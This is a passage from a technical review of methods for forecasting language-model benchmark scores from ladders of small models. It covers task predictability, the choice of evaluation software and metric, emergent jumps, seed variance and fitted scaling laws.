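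This is a serious problem when comparing training corpora but a much smaller one when forecasting a single recipe. Gadre and colleagues had already warned that relying on a single loss can be misleading when the training data differ, and advised fitting a separate curve for each corpus. For models trained on the same corpus, they found the exponential relation between loss and average error whether they measured loss on C4, RedPajama or RefinedWeb.

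Even for a single recipe, the loss is harder to forecast on some validation corpora than on others. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama, Gadre and colleagues missed the loss on C4 by 0.7% but the loss on RedPajama itself by 15.4%. The model did better than predicted on RedPajama, perhaps because such a long run is more likely to include near-copies of the validation text. For models trained on C4, the loss forecasts were also often poor on some text unlike the training data, namely code and the Penn Treebank (an old collection of text in which a placeholder replaces rare words). But on German web text they were never off by more than 7.6%, even though the training set had been filtered for English. This ordering would have been hard to guess in advance, so it makes sense to test the loss fit on the chosen validation corpus before using the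 fit to forecast scores.

### The same task in different test software

Two groups can use the same name for a benchmark but test different things. To see how much this matters, Lourie, Hu and Cho added a second set of models, DataDecide, which Magnusson and colleagues trained to study the choice of data. They used 200 checkpoints, covering five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training corpora, and eight points during training. They measured each checkpoint's loss on C4 so that both sets of models could share an axis. Of the ten tasks that appear in both sets, the researchers single out three whose trends differ.

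Gadre and colleagues ran their tests with LLM Foundry, while Magnusson and colleagues used a package called OLMES. OLMES puts five selected worked examples in every prompt, while LLM Foundry uses zero to ten on these 46 tasks. The packages also differ in their prompts, in whether a task is multiple choice or text completion, and sometimes in the number of answers offered. The two sets of models also have different architectures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the software.

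On MMLU, scores rise in both sets, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter differ greatly. The paper doesn't establish why, but the answer format is a plausible cause, because small models tend to guess when they have to pick a letter.

CommonsenseQA changes more, from a clean trend in DataDecide to a nonmonotonic one in the other set. One known difference is that LLM Foundry offers four answers instead of the usual five. If the evaluator scores each answer separately, removing a wrong answer can never hurt a model, and it helps weak models most. Guessing goes from 20% to 25%, while a model that was right 90% of the time gains at most about 2.5 points if the wrong answer removed is a random one. This narrows the gap between weak and strong models, so the same amount of noise obscures more of the trend. That may be part of the explanation, but it wouldn't by itself make better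 models score worse than weaker ones. Differences in prompts or architecture probably contribute too.

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, is trendless in DataDecide. The researchers attribute this to the DataDecide models covering too narrow a range of losses. The trend does appear among Gadre and colleagues' models, which cover a wider range. For example, suppose that accuracy on some task rises by ten points whenever the loss falls by 1, and that individual models scatter around the trend by about two points. Among models spread evenly over a loss range of 2, the trend accounts for about 89% of the variation in scores. Over a range of 0.4, the same trend accounts for only 25%, and most people looking at the plot would see no trend.

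So only MMLU and CommonsenseQA show a change in the relation itself, and the cause is uncertain in both cases. Ten shared tasks are too few to estimate how often a change of software makes a forecast unreliable, but these two cases show that a task someone else found predictable may not be predictable in a new set-up.

### What the 39% measures

Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks by eye so that their conclusions wouldn't depend on one particular formula. They argue that researchers who might disagree about individual plots might just as easily disagree about formal criteria. This is reasonable, since a cutoff such as "R² above 0.9" would also have been arbitrary and would have penalized tasks that improve steadily along some other curve. Still, the line between "without too much variation" and "varies greatly" is subjective, and they don't report checking whether a second group of people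 would sort the plots the same way. If five of the 28 irregular tasks were borderline and were reclassified as predictable, predictable tasks would make up exactly half of the total rather than a minority.

It is unclear whether these counts include SIQA, a test of social common sense. Lourie, Hu and Cho say they left it out of their analyses because LLM Foundry once shipped a faulty answer key for it, which Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their experiments. But 18 and 28 add up to 46, the length of the original list with SIQA on it. Dropping the task would change the result only to 38% or 40%.

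The choice of tasks matters more, because the 46 aren't a random sample of the tasks a developer might care about. MosaicML assembled the collection, and 15 of the tasks come from BIG-bench. If the sample were random, a count of 18 would give a 95% range of about 26% to 54% for the share of tasks that is predictable. The real uncertainty is wider, because HellaSwag, MMLU, a simple arithmetic test and a test of gender bias each appear twice in slightly different forms. Such pairs are likely to behave alike, so the collection contains fewer than 46 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers point out that the tasks, training corpora and validation sets are all well known. That is good support for their claim that irregular scaling is easy to find in popular tests, but it doesn't make 39% a valid estimate for tasks in general.

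The models were also small. Of the 104 in the collection, 95 had at most 411 million parameters, and many of the tasks were too hard for them. Scoring well above chance probably makes a task much more likely to improve predictably, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A small model beat chance by ten points on 17 tasks, one of which, CommonsenseQA, is nonmonotonic. At most 16 of the 17 can therefore be predictable, so at least two of the 18 predictable tasks must have failed the ten-point screen.

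Finally, a task can improve smoothly and still be hard to forecast. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe the shape of existing results. They did not test how often a curve fitted to the smaller models came close to the results of the largest. ARC-Easy has one of the smooth curves, yet Gadre and colleagues' forecasts of the largest model's error on it were off by more than a quarter for two of the three training corpora. The 39% figure may therefore be too optimistic, but it may also be too pessimistic in another respect, because the preprint describes the breakthrough tasks as better fitted by a sigmoid, which Meta and others use in their forecasts. If a ladder includes some models past the sudden rise, a forecaster may be able to predict the rest of the curve.

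### Models that are well above chance

The 39% figure is weak evidence about stronger models. Even the largest model in the collection got nearly half the answers wrong on the 17 easier tasks, so the plots hardly cover accuracies between, say, 70% and 95%, where a developer of a strong model would be working. Once accuracy on a task is clearly above chance, the developer no longer has to predict when improvement will start, which is a common source of error. Krajewski and colleagues, who report accurate forecasts on popular benchmarks, similarly found that their fits could be brittle below a certain amount of compute, which differed from task to task. With a ladder of larger models, more than 18 of these 46 tasks should therefore be predictable, though how many more is unknown.

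At any model size, a 60-question test is noisy, and a change of prompt or answer format can alter a trend. The tasks that matter for strong models are also different. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), earlier downstream scaling laws had not been tested on benchmarks such as graduate-level science questions and olympiad programming. A collection built around short answers can't show whether scores on those benchmarks rise smoothly.

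The authors claim less than some people who quote them. They describe downstream scaling laws as unreliable "under current practice" and compare them to early neural networks, which were hard to train until people learned how to design and initialize them. Better ways of measuring and fitting might make these forecasts routine too. The authors also acknowledge that the two projects whose models they reused may share biases they missed.

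### How later papers use the figure

Later work has mostly cited the result instead of testing it, and the descriptions have moved away from the original finding. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites it as evidence that only a minority of downstream scaling laws "extrapolate reliably", which is a stronger claim than the original sorting of curves by shape supports. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* stays closer to what the plots show, citing the result for the view that no single family of formulas can describe every task.

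*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares the result with the more encouraging one from Krajewski and colleagues, and reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law under controlled conditions. But controlled conditions can't fully explain the difference, because Gadre and colleagues also trained their models under such conditions, and performance on most of the 46 tasks still scaled irregularly.

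In their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, Lourie, Cho and other co-authors argue that the difficulty of tuning hyperparameters carries over to downstream laws and gets worse, because there are several stages of training and many evaluations. This makes sense for a curve of score against compute, where a badly tuned model scores worse than a well-tuned one trained with the same compute. It is less convincing as an explanation of the 28 irregular tasks, whose plots show score against loss. They also rely on the finding that models with equal loss and equal training data have equal abilities. If so, poor tuning raises a model's loss and changes its score to match, so the model stays on the curve. Tuning could leave gaps in such a plot, but it shouldn't make the curve bend downward.

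*Signal and Noise* (2025) adds measurements to the sorting, which was done by eye. It used Bhagia and colleagues' ladder to forecast the scores of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 30 tasks, and compared the error of each forecast with the noise in that task's score. Noisier tasks tended to have larger errors. When a score is noisy, a single forecast may also come close or miss by luck. The paper recommends basing decisions on tasks where both the error and the noise are low. It also found that some single tasks were easier to forecast than averages over several tasks, so averaging is not always the safer choice.

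### Checks to run on a model ladder

Lourie, Hu and Cho conclude that investigators have to verify a scaling law in their own setting, with plots and regression diagnostics. A developer with a ladder of small models can start by plotting each task separately, with a point for each model and a line at chance level. It helps to add bars for the sampling error, which is about √(p × (1 − p) / n) for a test with n questions and a share p of correct answers. If most of the points lie within a bar's length of chance, there is no trend to extend yet. If the trend reverses in the last few points, a formula that can only go up will hide the reversal.

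The next step is to report how well the curve fits each task, not only the average. R² alone is a poor summary, as the BoolQ example shows, so the report should also give the range of losses and the typical miss in points of accuracy. A plot of the misses against loss is also worth including, because it can show that the curve has the wrong shape. If the curve is too low for all the largest models and too high for the mid-sized ones, its forecast for an even larger model will probably be too low as well. Predicting the accuracy of a large model left out of the fit is still a better test than any of these.

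The last step is to keep the set-up the same for the ladder and the target model. The set-up covers the training data, tokenizer, validation corpus, test software version, prompt, number of worked examples, number of answers offered and answer format. Changing the training data can invalidate a forecast on some tasks but not others. Krajewski and colleagues found that a model trained only on C4 kept improving at general question answering while its code and math scores fell back toward chance. Scores copied from someone else's paper are risky because the set-up may differ. The developer should also read some of the questions and answers, because the answer key can be wrong, as it was for SIQA. If anything in the tests has changed, the developer should run all the small models through the new version, which takes very little compute compared with training them. When Lourie, Hu and Cho needed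 losses on C4 for the DataDecide models, a pass over the validation text took about ten minutes.

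## Why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss

Even with a fixed set-up, a forecaster can predict the task loss well and still get the accuracy wrong. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answers, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depends on the probability it gives to a few specific wrong answers, which the usual scaling laws leave out.

### From log-probability to accuracy

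Schaeffer and colleagues followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score, and measured at each step how closely the result still tracked compute. They used five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag, both ARC tests and MMLU. They took each question on its own and calculated the correlation, across the models and checkpoints of a family, between training compute and the score on that question. A rank correlation of 1 means that more compute always brought a better score. They illustrate the steps with ARC Challenge, and the other benchmarks showed a similar pattern:

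1. The evaluator starts with the log-probability of the right answer, measured against everything the model could have written. About 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
2. The evaluator converts the log-probability into a probability. This leaves the models in the same order, so the rank correlations don't change.
3. The evaluator ignores everything except the listed answers, and divides the probability of the right one by the total for all of them. Only about 40% of questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
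4. The evaluator marks the question as correct if the right answer has the largest share. The correlations fell further.

Some researchers replace the last step with the Brier score. For each listed answer, it takes the difference between the model's share and the ideal share (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others), squares it, and adds up the results. A lower score is better. The Brier score changes gradually, and using it weakened the correlation with compute only slightly further, but it could not restore the correlation lost in step 3. Accuracy had the weakest correlation with compute. This ordering of the measures held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

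Part of the fall in the last step comes from scoring each question as 0 or 1. Suppose that the four smaller of eight models get a question wrong and the four larger ones get it right. The score never falls as the models get larger, but the rank correlation is only 0.87 because the models within each group have the same score. If only the largest model gets the question right, the correlation is 0.58. But the share in step 3 is continuous, so the fall from 90% to 40% needs another explanation.

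### How a better loss can produce a wrong answer

Accuracy is harder to forecast than loss because wrong answers also gain and lose probability as models grow. In an invented example, a small model gives the right answer to a four-choice question a probability of 0.02, the strongest wrong answer 0.01, and the other two 0.005 each. The remaining 0.96 goes to other text the model might have written. A larger model gives the right answer 0.04 and the strongest wrong answer 0.05, and leaves the other two unchanged.

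| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 3.22 |
| Right answer's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Result | correct | wrong |

The larger model is better by the measure that scales predictably, and worse by every measure that compares the answers with one another.

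Schaeffer and colleagues found that in real models, the probabilities of right and wrong answers usually rise together as compute increases. This is probably because test writers choose wrong answers that sound plausible, and larger models are better at predicting plausible text. The relation is loose, though. Among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers varied by many orders of magnitude.

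A model gets a four-choice question right if it gives the right answer a larger share of the probability than any other choice. This is certain when the share is above 50% and impossible when it is below 25%. Between those values, the result also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. With a share of 40%, the model is correct if the three wrong answers have 20% each, and wrong if one of them has the whole 60%.

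Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel over a whole benchmark, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another affects the score only when one of them is close in probability to the right answer. The average probability of the wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to how many questions the model gets wrong. Average accuracy can still be predictable, though. Bhagia and colleagues forecast HellaSwag accuracy fairly well from the loss on right answers alone. With one training recipe and thousands of questions, the probabilities of wrong answers apparently vary regularly enough for a fitted curve to work. That might not hold after a change of training data, which could make different wrong answers plausible.

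One possible fix is to fit a separate trend to each answer to each question, right or wrong, and predict when one will overtake another. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this but leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends accurately. They already had every model's scores and did not try to forecast those of a larger model, so their correlations show at which step predictability falls, but not how large the resulting error is in points of accuracy.

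### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Accuracy can also stay flat and then rise sharply, as it did on the breakthrough tasks among the 46 in Gadre and colleagues' study. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases, which they called emergent abilities. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOPs did much better.

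Even the people who trained a model can misread a flat accuracy curve. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, with one worked example in the prompt. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance with a broadly similar design and about eight times the compute.

The model size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance but two larger, older models, with 137 and 175 billion parameters, did not. On the six emergent tasks where they checked the loss, it was already improving in small models whose scores were flat. They suspected that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress on long answers, but thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because classification tasks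 showed them too.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric explains many of the jumps. Suppose that an answer has n tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that the evaluator accepts only a perfect answer. If errors are independent, then:

accuracy ≈ p^n

Errors in real answers are not independent, as the researchers acknowledge, but the formula gives curves of about the right shape. For an invented test with 20-token answers, it gives:

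| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score rises from almost zero to 82%. A short test can make the jump look even more abrupt. On 100 questions, the model in the first row has nearly a one in three chance of scoring zero, which would make it seem to have no ability.

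This kind of jump is much easier to forecast than the fluctuations among wrong answers. A developer can extrapolate the per-token accuracy and raise the result to the twentieth power. The extrapolation has to be precise, though, because a per-token accuracy of 0.97 gives 54% correct answers and 0.98 gives 67%.

The researchers tested this account on four GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by the number of tokens to change, add or delete to reach the correct answer, progress was smooth. This is strong evidence for arithmetic, because only the scoring changed. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest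 was 26 times the size of the next largest, so even a gradual rise could look like a jump.

Their evidence on other tasks is less direct. In a hand-labeled list of emergent abilities on BIG-bench, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. But this would be unremarkable if most BIG-bench tasks relied mainly on those two. The researchers also plotted Brier scores for tasks on which LaMDA, a Google model family, had jumped under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared. Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in small image networks. The networks improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a cutoff.

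All three researchers also worked on the later study of multiple-choice scores, which found that using the Brier score doesn't restore predictability. The two results are compatible, because a curve can be smooth without being easy to extrapolate. The 2023 paper claims only that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly does not rule out real ones.

### Loss thresholds

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng et al., 2024) examines whether any jumps in performance survive a change of metric. The study trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the largest with 32 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion training tokens, and plotted their scores on twelve benchmarks against training loss. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, the school math test GSM8K,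 a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and a Chinese exam called C-Eval), every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores rose gradually rather than jumping.

The researchers also measured the right answer's probability and the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability stayed at chance level until about the same loss, then rose. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this improvement was not real progress. On a four-choice test, a model that always puts all its probability on A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each answer a quarter gets 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that the model has become less overconfident. On MMLU and C-Eval, the score fell below 0.75 only after the threshold.

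They raise the same objection to the 2023 paper's smooth Brier curves for LaMDA. They calculate that only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks in that plot. This result depends on their assumption that the plot shows the score divided by the number of answers, but a forecaster should still check what a model that ignores the question would score before treating a smooth improvement as progress on a task.

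A smooth fall in the loss on right answers can mislead in a similar way. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which right and wrong answers became more probable together for most of training, and their probabilities diverged only near the end. Until then, the task loss would improve without the model getting better at choosing between them.

The threshold is good evidence against the idea that metrics explain everything, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Du and colleagues did not report continuous measures for the two math tests, where scoring only the final number of a long solution could hide gradual progress. The answer format may also matter on MMLU, since small models tend to guess when asked to pick a letter. But format can't be the whole explanation, because models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt. The researchers think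 the results differ because MMLU is harder.

Other developers can't use the figure of 2.2, since it depends on the tokenizer and the text. The researchers also couldn't check the threshold on two open model families, because Pythia never scored above chance on MMLU or GSM8K and the LLaMA results they needed were not public. If every model in a developer's ladder has a loss above the threshold, the developer will see only a flat line in accuracy. With some methods, developers can still get information from models that score zero, for example by giving the models hints, but these methods require more than the scores.

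### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

A ladder usually has one model of each size, trained from one random seed, which sets the model's starting values and often the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in their seeds and found that on some tasks the results fell into two groups, with few in between.

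In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and others did not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped suddenly, but the share of successful runs and the average score among them mostly rose gradually.

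As an invented example, suppose that a successful run scores 80% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success at four successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The average score rises evenly, from 12.5% to 27.5%, 42.5% and 57.5%. But a developer who trains one model of each size will see only a score of 5% or 80% each time, and may conclude that the ability appeared at the second size, the fourth, or not at all. An unlucky run can even make the score seem to fall with scale.

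The runs still split into two groups when the researchers scored addition with a smoother metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, instead of exact match. They also found two groups on a grammar test. Most six-layer networks learned the correct English rule for forming questions and scored 100%, while others learned a simpler wrong rule and scored 0%. The loss on ordinary training text, by contrast, was smoothly distributed around one value.

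Their experiment closest to a normal language model used Qwen2.5, an open model family. To avoid 80 full training runs, they made 80 versions of a 500-million-parameter model by randomizing its last attention layer and output layer, then continued training each on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of models scored near 0% and the other scored 25%, which is chance level, or more. With over 20% MMLU questions, all 80 scored around or above chance, as did a model three times larger with only 10%. The split also appeared in the loss. Because 25% is only chance level, the main difference between the groups was whether a model had learned to give a valid answer. This is weak evidence that luck would lead full pretraining runs to produce models with different knowledge.

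In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside ordinary pretrained models. They gave short prompts, such as a sequence of numbers to repeat, to Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied with the seed, and in some of the smaller models it never happened. It came earlier on average in larger models, and all ten models at both 160 and 410 million parameters learned to repeat the sequence.

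The leaps coincided with changes in the network's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. For each task, the researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads just after a leap and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the heads were evidently a large part of the cause. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these leaps, because they appeared in the probability itself. But the researchers tested small models on single prompts, and a benchmark that draws on hundreds of such skills, each learned at a different time, could still improve smoothly.

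Changing the metric removes much of the suddenness in arithmetic, but the bend on MMLU and C-Eval and the split between seeds remain. How many reported jumps would survive such a change is unknown. Zhao and colleagues, citing the 2023 paper, say 8% of those on BIG-bench would, but this misreads the paper's figure of 92%. The other 8% appeared under two further metrics, and the paper doesn't establish that they would persist under a smoother one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also concludes that the metric explains some cases and not others, and it leaves open which jumps in behavior reflect a real change inside the model.

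The seed results matter most for planning when the largest ladder models only sometimes learn an ability. Training a few extra seeds of the small models takes little compute and shows whether the scores split into high and low groups. If they do, a forecast for a single large run should include a probability of failure, because the average score may be one that no run would get.

### Choosing what to measure

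A smooth measure provides usable data even from models whose accuracy is still at chance. It also provides more information per question, so a shorter test may be enough. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo recommend continuous or linear metrics for forecasting, and large test sets for those who prefer all-or-nothing scores.

For multiple-choice tests, the log-probability of the right answer is the most predictable measure, but it doesn't show how probable each wrong answer is. The gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and the most probable wrong answer tracks accuracy more closely, because the model is correct exactly when the gap is positive. In the four-choice example above, the gap falls from 0.69 to −0.22 while the loss improves. The gap will probably be harder to extrapolate than the log-probability of the right answer because, like the share in step 3, it depends on the wrong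 answers.

Users, however, often care about the all-or-nothing result. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that the abrupt metric is often the one that matters, and that researchers may be unable to predict it from a smoother one. It adds that researchers may be choosing smooth metrics in hindsight, after seeing the abrupt metric jump. This is a fair objection to much of the evidence from 2023, which came from reanalyzing jumps that others had already reported. It applies less to OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding performance, which the company registered before training ended.

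The objection suggests some precautions. A developer can choose the smooth measure before seeing the large model's results, forecast it, and then convert the forecast into the score that users care about. The developer should test the conversion separately on a model left out of the fit, because wrong answers and long outputs cause problems at this step. The developer should also report both forecasts, since a small change in the smooth measure can mean a large change in the score. On the 20-token test, for example, a rise in per-token accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97 would raise the share of correct answers from 36% to 54%.

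## Choosing and fitting the curve

After choosing a task and a measure, a forecaster chooses the curve to fit to the small models' results. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple propose a single curve from compute to accuracy instead of the two curves of a two-stage forecast, and report that it predicts larger models' accuracy better.

### A direct law with two constants

Their law is:

−log Q = A / C^a

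C is training compute, and Q is accuracy corrected for chance, so Q is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The forecaster estimates the constants A and a separately for each benchmark. The left side is 0 when the model gets everything right and grows without limit as accuracy approaches chance. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by the same fraction.

The researchers use the logarithm because accuracy on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag rose faster and faster at low compute, then more slowly. Under a plain power law, accuracy can only rise more and more slowly, whereas a power law for log accuracy gives an S-shaped curve with just two constants. The formula has no irreducible term, because the researchers assume that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly. Mislabeled and ambiguous questions make that false for many benchmarks, so the paper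 includes a variant with a lower ceiling. The curve always rises, so it can't describe a task on which larger models do worse.

This version works only if every model has the same token-to-parameter ratio. For a ladder with several ratios, the researchers use parameters and tokens separately:

−log Q = A/N^a + B/D^b

This is the Chinchilla formula without its irreducible loss term. The held-out runs were all those that used more than 6 × 10^21 FLOPs or had 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio tried. Predictions for these runs were off by an average of 1.8 points, or 6.4% of the true score, compared with 0.9 points for the runs used in the fit.

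A third version, for coding tests, predicts the chance that at least one of several attempts at a problem succeeds. On HumanEval, its predictions were off by 2.8 points on average for larger training runs or more attempts than the fit included.

### How well it predicted larger models

The evidence comes from 130 training runs of up to 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion tokens. The main set of models trained on 75% web text, 15% code and 10% math. The central test used models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted the law to runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and forecast the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger.

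They also tried a curve with a break, which Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023. It follows one power law at low compute and gradually changes to another at higher compute, so it can describe a task on which progress speeds up or slows down. It has six constants instead of two. The table gives the average misses on the larger runs.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Direct law (points) | Curve with a break (points) | Direct law (% of true score) |
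|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | school science | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| SciQ | science questions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| PIQA | everyday physics | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | common sense | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| WinoGrande | resolving pronouns | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| WebQS | factual questions | 1.7 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
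| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | school math | 5.6 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| HumanEval | programming | 1.7 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| LBPP | harder programming | 1.5 | 0.7 | 13.4 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |

The direct law and the curve with a break each came closer on six of the twelve benchmarks, although the difference on SciQ is negligible. Their average misses were nearly equal, at 4.7% of the true score for the direct law and 5.0% for the curve with a break. The main reasons to prefer the direct law are that it is simpler and that its results depended less on which runs were in the fit.

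Developers can use a curve with a break to describe a sudden improvement after it has happened, but not to predict one, because models on one side of a break give no information about the other side.

### Why two stages did worse

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their law with two-stage forecasts made from the same runs. The direct law missed by 2.0% of the true score and the curve with a break by 2.7%. The two-stage forecasts missed by 6.4% with an S-shaped link from loss to accuracy and by 6.7% with a straight line. The paper describes these figures as averages over all benchmarks, but the first two equal the averages of the first five rows in the table above, all multiple-choice tests. The comparison therefore seems to leave out the other seven benchmarks, including GSM8K, where the direct law had its largest error in points.

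The researchers blame compounding errors, because the second curve adds its own error to the error in the loss forecast. Suppose the error in the loss typically shifts the accuracy forecast by 2.3 points, as an error of 0.01 can on Bhagia and colleagues' HellaSwag curve, and the second curve would typically miss by 1.5 points even with the right loss. If the two errors are independent, the final forecast typically misses by √(2.3² + 1.5²), or about 2.7 points.

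That is a real disadvantage, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. A direct curve still includes the uncertainty about how loss will fall with compute, absorbed into its constants. The two-stage forecasts also fitted the smaller runs less well, typically missing by 1.7 and 2.3 points, compared with 1.1 for the direct law. The paper's text says that they often fitted better, but its averages show the opposite. Accuracy tracked loss closely, with an R² above 0.95 for nearly every loss the researchers tried, so the weak part was probably the curve from compute to loss, or the extension of the curve from loss to accuracy beyond the data.

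The number of constants may also matter, because extra constants let a curve fit noise. The S-shaped link alone has four, twice as many as the entire direct law. The curve with a break fit the smaller runs most closely (0.7 points) but predicted the larger ones less accurately than the direct law did.

A developer doesn't have to pick one method in advance. The direct law suits programming tests, because many different programs can pass and there is no single correct answer whose loss can be measured. With a two-stage forecast, the developer can use data from checkpoints and, if the forecast fails, see which stage caused the error. Bhagia and colleagues, for example, traced their large misses on the ARC tests to the loss forecast. When the developer can make both forecasts, a large gap between them is a useful warning that at least one is inaccurate.

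### Does this answer the 39% finding?

The direct law worked under fairly narrow conditions. The small and large runs used the same architecture, training recipe and data mixture. When the researchers trained a second set of models on C4 alone, they had to fit new constants, and only eight of the benchmarks had scores more than ten points above chance. In the main test, they also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance.

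The forecast also covered a short distance. The runs in the fit spanned a factor of 2,000 in compute, and the forecast went at most 6.7 times further. The 7-billion-parameter target of Bhagia and colleagues used about 80 times the compute of their largest small run. On the ARC tests, the direct law missed by one or two points and the two-stage forecast missed by eight to ten, but any comparison of these results has to account for the difference in distance.

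Krajewski and colleagues tested fits to smaller runs by lowering the boundary between fitted and held-out runs to as little as 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. On most benchmarks the direct law's average error stayed fairly low, while the two-stage forecasts became reliable only when fitted to larger runs. This is some evidence that the direct law can extrapolate by more than a factor of 6.7. But when the boundary is low, many of the held-out runs are only a little larger than the fitted ones, so a low average error is only weak evidence that the law predicts the largest runs well.

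The studies also use different tasks. None of Apple's twelve benchmarks come from BIG-bench, which supplied many of the 46 tasks behind the 39% figure, and the Apple team warns that scores on such tests can improve in steps or change direction. At least four of the twelve (ARC-Easy, PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA) are also among the 17 easier tasks in Gadre and colleagues' average. So both findings can be true. A developer with good small models can reasonably expect a short forecast to work on a mainstream benchmark, but the Apple study does not estimate how many tasks in general would follow the law.

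### How one low score can distort the forecast

An invented example shows why the five-point rule matters. A developer has two small models and a test with free-form answers, so chance level is practically zero. The model trained with 10^20 FLOPs scores 2%, and the one trained with 10^21 FLOPs scores 10%. Their values of −log Q are 3.91 and 2.30, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by 0.59. At that rate, two more tenfold increases would bring it to 0.80 at 10^23 FLOPs, an accuracy of 45%.

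If the smaller model had scored 4% instead of 2%, its −log Q would be 3.22, and each tenfold step would multiply −log Q by 0.72.

| Compute (FLOPs) | If the first score is 2% | If the first score is 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2% | 4% |
| 10^21 | 10% | 10% |
| 10^22 (forecast) | 26% | 19% |
| 10^23 (forecast) | 45% | 31% |

A two-point increase in the weakest model's score lowered the forecast by 14 points, because a better small model makes progress look slower. On a test with 150 questions, two points is only three more correct answers. Even with 1,000 questions, a measured score of 2% is compatible with a true score between about 1.1% and 2.9%, and that range alone gives forecasts from 54% down to 38%.

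The forecast error depends as much on how far the forecaster extrapolates as on the noise in the scores. At 6.7 times the compute of the larger model, the two forecasts are 23% and 17%, only about five points apart. A third model would help even more. Suppose the developer trains one with 10^22 FLOPs, gets 26%, and fits the law to the upper two models. A two-point error in the lower of those two scores (12% instead of 10%) then moves the forecast for 10^23 FLOPs by only three points, from 45% to 42%. Very low scores therefore make this fit less accurate unless the forecaster gives them little weight.

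### The same data can give different curves

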